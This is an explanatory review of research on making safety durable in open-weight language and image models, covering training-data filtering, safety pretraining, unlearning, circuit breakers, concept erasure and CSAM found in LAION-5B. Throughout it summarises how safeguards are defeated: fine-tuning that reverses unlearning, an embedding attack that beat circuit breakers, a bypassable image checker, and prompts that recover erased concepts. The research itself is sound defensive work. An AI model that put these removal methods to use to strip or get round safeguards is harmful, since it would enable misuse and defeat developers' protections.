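Filtering works on facts that appear in few documents and that a model cannot easily infer, but rudeness or a willingness to help with a crime requires no particular fact. O'Brien and colleagues tested this difference on two models from Maini and colleagues' work on safety in pretraining. One of the models had been trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. It was only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests, and it was much easier to mislead with a prompt full of examples of compliance. O'Brien and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis. Both models had only 1.7 billion weights.

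Filtering out abuse can also leave a model less able to recognise it. Earlier studies summarised by Rathi and Radford found that models trained on less toxic text were worse at identifying toxicity and harder to train to respond to it properly. Abusive messages consist largely of ordinary words, so a model trained without examples of abuse can still produce it, but its training data lacked the contexts in which those words do harm.

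Removing specialised knowledge has a different effect. When Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, the model with medical tokens removed refused about twice as many as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more general requests. They think it learned to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is easier than judging whether a message is abusive. After document filtering, however, the model refused general requests almost as often as medical ones. Filtered models also had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could probably train them to refuse medicine as a whole but not one branch of it.

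Some knowledge, such as how to find software flaws, is useful to both attackers and defenders, and Casper and colleagues list this overlap as an unsolved problem. They also conclude from the research so far that removing a whole field of science gives more durable results than removing a niche topic within it.

### What filters delete by mistake, and what they miss

On labelled test documents, the keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the relevant ones, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were relevant, depending on the test set. The classifier was supposed to clear the irrelevant documents, but its low threshold led it to delete many of them, including an encyclopedia article on a college basketball tournament cancelled because of Covid-19, a news report on oil prices during the pandemic, and a programmer's question about protecting code from copying.

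Filtering training data harms legitimate science more than unrelated subjects such as basketball. Most of the documents deleted from the final stage of pretraining were scientific papers, including work on Crohn's disease and hepatitis B. In Glarou and Jaggi's billion-weight model, filtering out medicine raised the loss on medical questions by 1.27 and on biology questions by 0.44, about a third as much. The loss on other subjects changed by 0.03.

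*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports an Anthropic experiment that filtered information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of a model's training data. Overly aggressive filters mainly harmed the model's performance in chemistry and biology. At the threshold the researchers chose, harmless abilities did not drop significantly, but accuracy on the weapons questions fell only from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction in accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing ((33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33). They did not test whether fine-tuning would reverse the reduction.

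Their experiments also show that a filter is hard to check in advance. A large model working from written instructions was the best classifier on artificial test documents. But when they added it as a second check on real training data, the model trained on that data scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than one trained without filtering. A developer may therefore discover that a filter is bad only after an expensive training run.

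A filter can also miss documents it should delete. Rathi and Radford found that even a small increase in labelling errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by deleting anything remotely suspicious, but the model will then perform somewhat worse on everything else. Filters built for English can also fail on other languages. *Deep Ignorance* used an English web collection and a classifier trained only on English, which may explain why the filter deleted harmless translation exercises. A model trained on many languages could learn the same biology from a Russian or Chinese paper that an English keyword list does not match.

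Some researchers would rather confine the knowledge to one part of the model. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites evidence that such methods still work when developers have identified only half of the harmful examples, because what the model learns from the unlabelled ones tends to end up in the same part. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a version with a removable module for each of four subjects, including virology and cybersecurity. One training run yields 16 versions of the model, each with a different set of modules, so a vetted laboratory could use one that keeps its virology. In models of up to 5 billion weights, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering and held up about as well against a small amount of retraining. The tests measured only how well the models predicted text, and Anthropic has not used the method in its products.

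### What developers disclose

Several leading developers have said they filter pretraining data for harmful content. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed these statements in 2025 and found no precise details about what the developers had removed, how much they had removed, how they had done it, or how they had checked the result.

A developer's statement that it filtered its training data can convey little. In one sentence of the documentation for its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI reports that it filtered out harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing the filters from an earlier model, GPT-4o. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) adds that the company reduced several biology datasets by about half. Casper and colleagues cite gpt-oss as a case in which OpenAI's own tests found filtering ineffective. They say that missing information about how much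 data was filtered makes it hard to work out why other attempts at filtering succeeded.

Other documents are similarly brief. OpenAI's *GPT-5* documentation mentions classifiers that help keep explicit material out of the training data, but gives no amounts or test results. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists the removal of duplicates, personal data and pornography, and leaves harm-specific detection to future work. Stella Biderman, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that companies keep their pretraining methods secret for competitive reasons and because of copyright concerns (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025).

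## Making safe behaviour hard to remove

Filtering does little to change whether a model refuses to help with a crime. Developers have to do that through training. They can mix lessons about safety into pretraining, or train a finished model until it stops producing certain text. Both methods put the safeguard in the weights, and its value for an open-weight model depends on how much further training it takes to remove it.

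### Safety lessons in pretraining

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, labelled the training text of a small, 124-million-weight model instead of filtering it. They used a classifier to score each sentence for toxicity and put a "good" or "bad" label in front of it. The model still learned from toxic sentences, but as examples of what follows a "bad" label. When its outputs began with the "good" label, their average toxicity score was 0.0011 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained without labels. Adding the labels only during later fine-tuning was much less effective. But the label is part of the input, so anyone running the model could leave it out.

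Maini and colleagues used a richer mixture for SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion weights. They scored web pages for harm from 0 to 5 and treated the levels differently. They also trained a series of models to measure what each ingredient added. These models received post-training that included refusal examples and were then fine-tuned on school mathematics problems. Before this fine-tuning, a model pretrained on ordinary web pages looked about as safe as one pretrained on the full mixture. The table shows how often the models fulfilled harmful requests after it.

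| Pretraining data | Purpose | Harmful requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered web pages | Comparison | 38.8% |
| Only pages scoring 0 | Avoid harmful text altogether | 43.8% |
| + pages scoring 1 to 3, rewritten | Keep the facts and explain the risks | 33.6% |
| + refusal dialogues based on pages scoring 4 or 5 | Show which requests to decline | 25.1% |
| + educational articles based on those dialogues | Explain why the requests are wrong | 20.0% |
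| + tags on harmful text | Help the model separate harmful text from the rest | about 8% |

Training only on harmless pages gave worse results. Maini and colleagues think the model never learned how to respond to harmful text because it had not seen any. Each later row adds an ingredient to the row above, so the figures don't show what any ingredient would do on its own.

The tag is a special token that the researchers inserted at 5% of the positions in harmful passages. It works with a search procedure that keeps several possible continuations of an answer and, at each step, drops the half most likely to produce the tag next. The weights contain the association between the tag and harmful text but not the search procedure, so anyone who downloads the model can generate text without the search. The timing of the tags also matters, as the model fulfilled about 30% of harmful requests when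 the researchers introduced them only after pretraining.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, an overlapping team (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) varied when the safety material was introduced. Their models read only harmless pages for the first 0%, 20%, 60% or 100% of 600 billion tokens, and the safety mixture after that. With ordinary text generation, starting the mixture after 20% or 60% usually gave the safest model, and 20% did best after fine-tuning on mathematics. With the tag-based search, starting immediately was best. Models that started later also saw less safety material, but safety did not rise steadily with the amount, so timing seems to have its own effect.

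### Copying safety into another model

Safety pretraining requires a new base model, which few developers can afford to train just for this purpose. Shang and colleagues tried to transfer the result by distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model. They used SafeLM as the teacher and three ordinary pretrained models as students: SmolLM2 1.7B, which has the same design as SafeLM, and the larger Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3 8B.

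The student receives a prompt from the safety pretraining data and writes a continuation. At each step, both models assign probabilities to the next token, and training reduces the KL divergence of the student's probabilities from the teacher's. Training therefore corrects the student at points its own writing reaches, including harmful ones that the teacher would rarely reach. The Llama models divide text into tokens differently from the teacher, so the researchers matched up the tokens first and used related measures of distance. Ordinary instruction data has 30% of the weight in the training objective, to keep the student useful.

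All the models then went through one round of fine-tuning on mathematics problems.

| Model | Harmful requests fulfilled before | Harmful requests fulfilled after | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM 1.7B (teacher) | 0.2% | 0.8% | 27.4% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B, refusal training | 2.6% | 14.2% | 48.0% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B, distilled | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, refusal training | 0.6% | 18.7% | 51.3% |
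| Llama 3.2 3B, distilled | 1.7% | 11.6% | 51.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, refusal training | 0.5% | 16.7% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, distilled | 0.4% | 11.9% | 54.5% |

Distillation barely reduced the students' usefulness, but they kept only part of the teacher's durability, and the Llama models kept less of it than SmolLM2 did. The method also depends on the student learning from text it writes itself. When SmolLM2 learned from text written by the teacher, it fulfilled 0.3% of harmful requests before the mathematics training and 15.5% after, which is no better than refusal training.

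The advantage also disappears under deliberate attack. When Shang and colleagues replaced a tenth of the mathematics problems with harmful questions and answers, the distilled SmolLM2 gave harmful answers to 51% of a separate set of requests, compared with 57% for the refusal-trained version. With a fifth replaced, the two did about equally badly. The teacher was more resistant, giving harmful answers to 23% of requests with a fifth replaced and 41% with two fifths. Safety learned in pretraining is harder to remove than safety copied by distillation, but fine-tuning on harmful data weakens it too.

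The teacher, SafeLM, did poorly on general tests, scoring 26.6% on MMLU, where guessing would score 25%. Maini and colleagues had reported no loss of ability from safety pretraining, but they compared SafeLM with a model they had trained themselves on unaltered web pages. Shang and colleagues compared it with the published SmolLM2, whose developers report training it on about 11 trillion tokens. Sam and colleagues' models, trained on 600 billion tokens, solved only 5% to 7% of the mathematics problems regardless of when the safety lessons began, and SafeLM solved 5.3%. Much of the gap between SafeLM and SmolLM2 therefore probably comes from shorter training, not from the safety data. It remains unclear how safety pretraining would affect the abilities of a model good enough to sell.

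### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

Developers can also train a model against a particular subject during pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi did this with a method called *DETER*, which added training steps that made medical text less probable. In their billion-weight model, relearning the subject after DETER took 20 times as many tokens as after filtering alone. It took 14 times as many as after unlearning the subject at the end of pretraining, and nine times as many as after removing individual medical words from the training data.

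The advantage over filtering grew with model size, from 4 times at 224 million weights to 14 times at 521 million. The side effects in the largest model were modest. Compared with a model trained on everything, suppression raised the loss on general text by 0.01. It raised the loss on biology questions by 0.59, about a third more than filtering alone did, while it raised the loss on medical questions by 4.09, more than three times as much as filtering alone did.

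A model's initial ignorance is a poor guide to how long that ignorance will last, as Glarou and Jaggi's results show. Training programs keep running averages of recent changes to the weights and use them to choose the next change. When Glarou and Jaggi shared one set of averages between ordinary training and suppression, the finished model seemed to know far less medicine than when they kept separate sets, but nearly all of the extra effect vanished within the first few steps of fine-tuning. Sharing the averages also did much more damage to the model's knowledge of biology. With separate averages, the suppression was weaker at first but lasted at least as long.

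The twentyfold figure applies only to predicting medical papers. On medical exam questions, the model trained with individual words removed had caught up with the suppressed model by the end of a longer fine-tuning run. Even 20 times as many tokens is only 0.01% of the model's pretraining data, and fine-tuning on that many tokens or fewer overcame every method that Glarou and Jaggi tested.

### Unlearning after pretraining

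Unlearning methods are designed to remove knowledge of a subject from a model that has already learned it. Some make text on the subject less probable, as DETER does during pretraining. Another common method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's hidden states towards a random direction whenever it processes text on the subject, while keeping them unchanged on other text. RMU needs far less computation than pretraining a new model, and it works well at first.

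The effects of unlearning do not last. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) tested a range of unlearning methods against attacks that tried to recover biological knowledge. Every method failed against at least some attacks, and fine-tuning was especially effective. Casper and colleagues conclude from the wider literature that a few dozen steps of fine-tuning on harmful data usually undo the leading methods. Developers of new defences often report that their methods resist fine-tuning on thousands of examples or more, but the best result in other researchers' tests was resistance to several hundred steps. Methods whose effects last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

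*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) illustrates how quickly further training can undo unlearning. After unlearning, the chat model Zephyr 7B answered 26% of the WMDP biology questions correctly, about the level of guessing. After three training passes through a small set of examples, it answered 51% correctly, and with 60 examples it reached 63%. The paper's method, which adds an objective during unlearning, held the figure to 36% in the 60-example test. Other teams have not yet tested the method by attacking it.

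Even harmless fine-tuning can bring back removed knowledge. Shang and colleagues applied RMU to Zephyr 7B and then trained it on mathematics, and its score on biology questions without answer options rose from 28.1% to 36.3%. They also distilled ignorance into the original Zephyr 7B, using a filtered *Deep Ignorance* model as the teacher. That version's score started slightly higher, at 31.3%, but rose only to 32.0%. However, it was less useful, averaging 51.4% on general tests, compared with 56.9% after RMU.

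### Circuit breaking

Circuit breaking acts on the hidden states behind the whole of a harmful answer, not just its first few words. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, train a model on two sets of text, one harmful and one harmless, and compare its hidden states with those of the original model. If *h* is the original hidden state and *h*′ the new one, the objective is

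*L* = *a* × max(0, cos(*h*, *h*′)) + *b* × ‖*h* − *h*′‖.

The first part applies to harmful text. The cosine is 1 when the two states point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so training turns the new state away from the one that led to harmful output. The second part applies to harmless text and penalises any change. During training, *a* falls to half its starting value while *b* rises from zero to that same value.

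Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, (3, 4). If training leaves it unchanged, the cosine is 1 and the first part is at its maximum. If training changes it to (4, −3), the cosine is (3 × 4 − 4 × 3) / 25 = 0 and the first part is at its minimum. On harmless text, the same change would add √50, or about 7.1, to the second part.

With Llama 3 8B, the method cut the average share of harmful requests that succeeded across ten kinds of test from 38.1% to 3.8%. When the attacker wrote the beginning of a harmful answer for the model to continue, the share fell from 84.9% to 3.3%, so the method protects the later parts of an answer. The model's average score on a set of general tests fell only slightly, from 68.8 to 68.3.

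Within weeks, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reported a 100% success rate against these models, using a modified attack that alters the numbers representing the input. Someone with the model's weights can carry out such an attack, though an ordinary chatbot user cannot. Zou and colleagues designed circuit breakers to resist hostile prompts, not further training, and in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments even harmless fine-tuning disabled them.

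### Latent adversarial training

Another approach, latent adversarial training, attacks the model's hidden states during training so that the model learns to withstand the attack. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes the method, which repeats two steps. First, a program searches for a small change to the hidden states, within a fixed size limit, that makes a given harmful answer as probable as possible. Training then adjusts the weights so that the model gives a harmless answer despite the change. The next round searches for a new change that works against the adjusted weights.

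The researchers combined this with refusal training and a similar attack on the numbers that represent the input. On Llama 3 8B, supplying the start of a harmful answer worked in 48.8% of cases against the original model, 13.5% after additional refusal training alone and 6.8% after the combined method. The model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests, but its MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. This was a bigger loss than circuit breaking caused on the general tests used to evaluate that method. Training took nine times as much computation as refusal training alone.

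Sheshadri and colleagues also added latent attacks to three unlearning methods and found that the models needed more examples to relearn what they had lost. But training against changes to hidden states does not prepare a model for every change to its weights. Casper and colleagues note that defences of this kind train against only a narrow class of attacks, and suggest training against a wider variety.

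### What removal still costs

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) proves that removing all information about a subject from a model does not guarantee that the model will be slow to learn it. Such a guarantee would have made built-in safeguards easier to trust. Two sets of weights can produce exactly the same outputs and still learn at different speeds. As an extreme case, the paper constructs a tiny model that has no information about a task and learns it perfectly in one training step.

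Rosati and colleagues also tested the *Deep Ignorance* models. After 293 training updates on biology questions, the unfiltered model answered 68.9% of them correctly and the filtered model 58.5%. A quick change to the filtered model's weights, which did not affect its outputs, raised its score to 69.3%. They infer that filtering may add little or no resistance once an attacker can make such changes. That is a strong conclusion to draw from three short runs per model, when the original experiments continued for 10,000 steps. The altered filtered model also still scored lower than the unfiltered one on questions outside the training set, at 54.0% against 60.0%. But the result does show that a measured advantage can depend on an attacker not trying a quick change like this one.

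Methods that act during pretraining have done the most to make safe behaviour harder to remove. In the best case, removal takes thousands of training steps instead of dozens or hundreds, but Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps may take only minutes. Nearly all the evidence comes from models with 8 billion weights or fewer, and the evidence for DETER comes from models with about one billion at most. Removal may be harder in larger models, as it was in Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, but no developer can yet guarantee that it will take a minimum amount of effort.

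## Built-in safety in image generators

An image generator consists of several separately trained parts, and a safeguard in one may be much easier to remove than one in another. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) describes three parts of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open-weight model family. The text encoder turns the prompt into numbers, the generating network uses them to produce a compressed image, and an autoencoder expands that image to full size. Developers usually train only the generating network from scratch and reuse existing versions of the other two.

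Some models also come with a checker for the finished image. Stable Diffusion's developers documented its checker poorly and obscured its contents, so Rando, Paleka and colleagues reverse-engineered it in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022). The checker turns the image into a list of numbers and uses cosine similarity to compare it with a stored list for each unwanted concept. If any similarity exceeds a threshold, the user gets a black image. The stored concepts covered sexual content but not violence or gore.

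Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave out the checker, because it runs only after the picture is finished. The model needs its other parts to turn a prompt into a picture, so a user can't remove them but can retrain them. Black Forest Labs says it may contact known users of its largest FLUX.2 model at random to verify that they run the required filters or review pictures by hand, but it can't check users it doesn't know about. *OPSD-Erase* (2026) concludes that safety has to be built into the part that remains after release, which a developer can do through the training data or by editing the trained weights.

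### Training with and without unsafe images

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained the same image generator, with 1.2 billion weights, on collections that differed in size and in their share of unsafe images. The training images were synthetic, made with FLUX and Midjourney. LlavaGuard, an automatic classifier, flagged 96,000 of the 7.94 million images (1.2%) as unsafe, using nine categories that include nudity, violence, hate and weapons. The researchers removed the flagged images to lower the share to 0% and duplicated some of them to raise it to 5% and 9.6%. Friedrich works at Black Forest Labs, which supplied some of the computing.

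Each finished model then produced 10,000 pictures, 1,000 from ordinary prompts and 9,000 from prompts likely to elicit unsafe content. LlavaGuard judged the results.

| Training images | Unsafe images among them | Unsafe share | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.85 million | 0 | 0% | 16.6% |
| 7.94 million | 96,000 | 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 8.24 million | 412,000 | 5% | 25.5% |
| 8.64 million | 829,000 | 9.6% | 26.4% |
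| 1 million | 12,100 | 1.2% | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 96,000 | 9.6% | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 1,200 | 1.2% | 23.5% |

The unsafe outputs increase quickly at first and then level off. If *p* is the unsafe share in per cent, the curve that the researchers fitted is

unsafe outputs (%) = 16.6 + 10.6 × *p*^1.16 / (1.2^1.16 + *p*^1.16).

At *p* = 1.2, the fraction equals one half, so the unsafe share of the original collection already has half of its maximum effect. Cutting the share from 9.6% to 5% has almost no effect, while cutting it from 1.2% to zero removes about 4 points. Friedrich and colleagues describe the result at 1.2% as a seventeenfold amplification of the unsafe training data, but this is an overstatement because the model trained on no flagged images also produces most of those unsafe outputs.

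### Proportion or number

To separate the effect of the share of unsafe training images from the effect of their number, the researchers put the same 96,000 unsafe images into collections of 7.94 million and 1 million images. Unsafe outputs made up 20.6% of the total with the larger collection and 26.2% with the smaller one. When the researchers instead kept the share at 1.2% and cut the collection from 7.94 million to 1 million, the rate of unsafe outputs did not change significantly. It rose at 100,000 images, where the training data were much less varied. Above that size, the share of unsafe images seems to matter more than their number, so a developer that collects more data has to keep filtering at the same rate.

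One complication is that every model trained for 100,000 steps on 256 images at a time, so the model with the smaller collection saw each unsafe picture about eight times as often. Friedrich and colleagues checked whether this repetition mattered by training another model, with an unsafe share of 0.6%, for twice as long. By the end it had seen unsafe pictures about as many times as the 1.2% model had, but its share of unsafe outputs had risen only from 18.4% to 18.8%, compared with 20.0% for the 1.2% model on the same prompts. This supports the explanation based on proportion, although the evidence is a single training run and a gap of about one point.

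On ordinary prompts, between 0.5% and 1.5% of the images from each of the seven models were unsafe, with no trend as the share of unsafe training images grew. On the other prompts, the rate rose from 18.3% for the model trained on no unsafe images to 29.2% for the model trained on the largest share. A test that used only ordinary prompts would therefore miss the benefit of filtering. Filtering had no measurable effect on image quality.

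Whether a prompt produces an unsafe picture depends largely on chance. The researchers ran 256 prompts 16 times each on a model trained without flagged images. Only 2% of the prompts produced an unsafe picture every time, but about 43% did so at least once. A test that generates one picture per prompt is therefore a poor measure of what a persistent user can get.

### What remains after strict filtering

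After filtering, 16.6% of outputs were still unsafe, possibly because LlavaGuard had missed some unsafe training images. Friedrich and colleagues therefore added three more judges and kept only images that all four rated safe. This removed another 14.7% of the collection but lowered the rate of unsafe outputs only to 13.6%. Synthetic training data do not explain the remaining unsafe outputs either, since training on 1.5 million filtered photographs from the web raised the rate to 23.1%.

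The text encoder makes a bigger difference. With a standard encoder called CLIP, the model trained on filtered data produced 14.7% unsafe images. With SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to unlearn unsafe associations, it produced 9.6%. SafeCLIP with unfiltered data gave 13.0%, so combining the two safeguards worked better than using either alone. But the generating network learns to use the output of one particular encoder, so a developer has to choose the encoder before pretraining.

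The researchers also looked for a single direction in the original encoder's representations that separated unsafe prompts from safe ones, but removing it did not reduce the unsafe outputs. After ruling out other explanations, they infer that much of the remaining problem lies in the generating network, which can assemble an unsafe picture from things it learned separately. They did not observe this process directly.

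Fine-tuning on safe images undid much of the benefit of filtering. The researchers trained each model further on about 3,100 attractive pictures that all four judges had rated safe. The share of unsafe outputs rose from 16.6% to 25.3% for the model with no flagged training images, and from 26.4% to 32.2% for the model with the largest share of them. The filtered model was still safer, but by a smaller margin. The SafeCLIP model's safety also fell by about 9 points.

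In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, language models did not learn the biology that had been filtered out of their training data when they were later trained on harmless text. Image models may differ because fine-tuning on attractive pictures makes all their images more realistic, an explanation that Friedrich and colleagues suggest is plausible. If they are right, part of the earlier safety came from poor image quality, which a developer cannot rely on in a product meant to generate good images.

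### What the four judges can establish

The four judges differ widely on how many images are unsafe. For the model trained without flagged images, their rates are 16.6%, 9.2%, 19.3% and 9.2%. With all four, the rate rises as the unsafe share of the training images goes from 0% to 1.2% and then to 5%. The study is therefore good evidence that filtering helps, but its percentages depend on each judge's criteria for unsafe images. The fourth judge is Stable Diffusion's own checker, which doesn't detect violence and so can't confirm findings about violent images.

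Judges also make mistakes unrelated to content. In one run, fine-tuning for too long damaged the SafeCLIP model's pictures, and the visual artefacts caused LlavaGuard to flag them. Results also vary between training runs. A second set of runs reproduced the main results to within 0.4 points, but an earlier set gave results from 11% to 20% for the model without flagged images. That range is uncertain because the published table for the earlier set has the same five numbers in its first row and first column, which looks like a copying error.

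No automatic judge can determine whether a picture is illegal. Friedrich and colleagues did not train or test on CSAM or on sexual images of real people made without consent, and could not legally have done so. They warn against treating their rates as evidence about such content. Their categories mix lawful and unlawful material, and filtering affects some categories more than others. Weapons made up 37.5% of the flagged training images. Between the models trained on the smallest and largest shares of unsafe images, weapon images rose only from 2.9% to 3.7% of outputs, while nudity rose from 2.7% to 5.1%. Hate and self-harm showed no consistent relationship with the share of unsafe training images, perhaps because they depend more on context than on particular visual details.

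### Combining harmless concepts

Composition is a model's ability to combine things it has learned separately. The sample code for FLUX.2 includes a prompt for a hermit crab that uses a soda can as its shell, which a model could draw after seeing only ordinary crabs and cans. The same ability lets a model produce prohibited images that were never in its training data. US law defines CSAM as a visual depiction of sexually explicit conduct involving a person under 18. A model that has learned about children and about adult sexual content may combine the two, even if its developer removed every illegal image from its training data.

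Child safety organisations, including Thorn and All Tech Is Human, recommend removing pictures of children from any dataset that contains adult sexual content. Companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow these recommendations. Creţu and colleagues tested how well this works by training models on data from which they had removed images of children. They could not ethically or legally test for CSAM, so they used a child wearing glasses as a harmless substitute.

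Researchers first compared more than 20 ways of detecting children in captioned pictures. The best method found 94% of the pictures that showed a child, but it also flagged 35% of those that did not. In a collection of two billion images, of which 7% showed children, it would miss more than 8 million pictures of children. Checking the whole collection one image at a time would take about ten years at 0.17 seconds per image, though a company could divide the work among many machines.

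Filtering made the substitute image, a child with glasses, harder to produce, but a user needed only a few more attempts. Fine-tuning could restore the missing concept even when the filter had removed every picture of a child. Creţu and colleagues conclude that current filters for children give closed models limited protection and open-weight models none. Filtering also affected innocent requests, as the filtered models had trouble drawing playgrounds and produced fewer young women when asked for a "woman" or a "mother". It remains unknown how well results for the substitute image predict results for sexual content.

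Removing the sexual content instead would preserve a model's ability to draw families and schools. Black Forest Labs filters nudity and pornography partly to stop its models from combining lawful features into an unlawful picture. *No Safe Dose* supports this choice, because nudity was among the categories that filtering reduced most, though some nudity remained. Stable Diffusion 2 was also trained without the images that a classifier scored as most explicit, but other researchers later showed that it could still produce sexual content. Creţu and colleagues chose to filter children because "under 18" is easier to define than "sexually explicit".

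An earlier research model was trained without any pictures of people and could not draw people when prompted. This protects against a much wider range of misuse, but few customers would want such a model. Keeping sexual content out of any training set that includes pictures of children is still worthwhile, especially for a hosted model that users cannot fine-tune, but it does not prove that the model cannot combine the two.

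### Illegal images in LAION-5B

Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, found known CSAM in LAION-5B, an index of 5.8 billion links to captioned web images. Developers had used parts of this index to train Stable Diffusion. *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures* (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023) reported that the discovery changed the view of anti-abuse researchers. Until late 2023, they had thought that image generators produced sexual images of children only by combining adult pornography with innocent photographs.

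Thiel mainly compared digital fingerprints of the images with those of material that child protection organisations had already identified. Classifiers and searches for similar images found more candidates. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers did not view the abuse images themselves, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches where possible. The investigation found more than 3,200 suspected images. 404 Media reported that public chat messages showed LAION's leaders knew such material might enter their datasets.

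LAION, the non-profit behind the index, had filtered it before publication but withdrew it when the findings came out. LAION (2024) released a version without 2,236 of the links, including 1,008 that Thiel had identified as live. It considers 2,236 an upper limit for material known to its partner organisations, since many of the links were probably dead. It concluded that filters alone are not reliable enough for data on this scale and recommended checking against lists of known material.

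Thiel's investigation showed that illegal images can get past a developer's filters, but not how much they affected the models. The removed links were about one in 2.6 million, a far smaller share than any Friedrich and colleagues tested. The Stanford group thought the images probably influenced the models' output, and pictures of the same victim appeared several times, which could make them easier to learn. Composition still seems likely to account for more of the problem, because the models also learned from large amounts of adult pornography and ordinary photographs of children.

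### Editing a concept out of a trained model

Concept erasure changes a trained model's weights so that it no longer draws a chosen thing, such as a gun, nudity or a painter's style. It costs far less than training a new model on filtered data. One family of methods uses the model's own predictions. At each step, the generating network predicts the noise it should remove from the picture. Let *e*(*c*) be its prediction when the prompt names the concept and *e*(∅) its prediction with no prompt. The edited network then learns to predict

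*e*(∅) − λ × (*e*(*c*) − *e*(∅))

whenever the prompt names the concept, where λ sets the strength. Suppose one number in the prediction is 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 with the prompt "gun". With λ = 1, the new target is 0.2 − (0.5 − 0.2) = −0.1. The word "gun" now pushes the picture away from guns. Other methods directly change the layers through which the text influences the picture.

Erasing a concept can damage the rest of the model. In *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026), one method removed the target concepts in every test but lowered the score for how well pictures matched their prompts from 25.75 to 14.07. The paper's own method removed the concepts in 96.8% of tests and kept the score at 24.57.

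A model edited to remove a concept may also still be able to draw it. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) distinguish between making a concept less likely and interfering with the guidance that leads the model to it. They find a tension between limiting side effects and resisting hostile prompts. *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that fixed lists of test prompts can make erasure look more robust than it is, because indirect descriptions may still produce the concept.

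In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested models edited with six methods for erasing concepts. They recorded how the original model's hidden states responded to a concept, then added part of that response to the edited model as it generated images. Nudity came back in 48% to 77% of tests with the five methods they could audit for it, and bicycles in 81% to 100%. Most artistic styles and copyrighted characters hardly returned. Random changes of the same size usually had little effect. However, the added signal came from the original model and may have supplied some of the missing information, so a successful recovery shows that the edited model can still use the concept but does not show that it had kept all of it.

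Harmless fine-tuning can also bring back erased concepts. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used several methods to erase guns from Stable Diffusion, then trained the edited models on four pictures of a dog. The table shows how often attempts to produce a gun succeeded before and after this training.

| Erasure method | Standard test, before | Standard test, after | Optimised hostile prompts, before | Optimised hostile prompts, after |
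|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2% | 24% | 20% | 51% |
| UCE | 8% | 10% | 36% | 48% |
| ResAlign | 4% | 8% | 36% | 56% |
| SHACE | 0% | 6% | 10% | 16% |

ESD and UCE are established methods, ResAlign is a recent one designed to survive fine-tuning, and SHACE is the team's own. The damage depends on the test. ESD had a different result with another set of hostile prompts, whose success rate fell from 47% to 24%.

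SHACE identifies 30 attention heads, small units within the attention layers, that fine-tuning tends not to change, and leaves them unchanged during erasure. Li and colleagues reason that if erasure changed these heads, later training would pull them back towards their original behaviour. Without this restriction, successes on the standard test rose from 0% to 34% after fine-tuning. Leaving 30 randomly chosen heads unchanged kept the figure at 4%, about as low as with SHACE, but hostile prompts succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 16% for SHACE. The choice of heads therefore seems to matter mainly against hostile prompts. None of these methods guarantees that a concept will stay erased if someone deliberately trains the model on it again.

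### The trend across models

Newer image models have tended to produce more unsafe images. Friedrich and colleagues gave their test prompts to 17 open-weight models released between October 2022 and early 2026. The share of unsafe images rose by about 6 percentage points a year, though individual models varied a lot around that trend (the rank correlation with release date was 0.58). Hate and self-harm content rose fastest, while nudity stayed flat. This is consistent with *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), which found that the developers of eight open models had mostly tried to prevent pornography and neglected other risks.

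The trend may have causes other than developers weakening their safeguards. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, too, the more capable models carried more risk, probably because they follow complicated instructions better. *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (2026) argues that a model becomes more vulnerable to unsafe combinations as it gets better at combining harmless concepts. Size alone had little effect in *No Safe Dose*, where a model three times as large produced almost the same share of unsafe images. Better training and closer adherence to the prompt are more likely causes.

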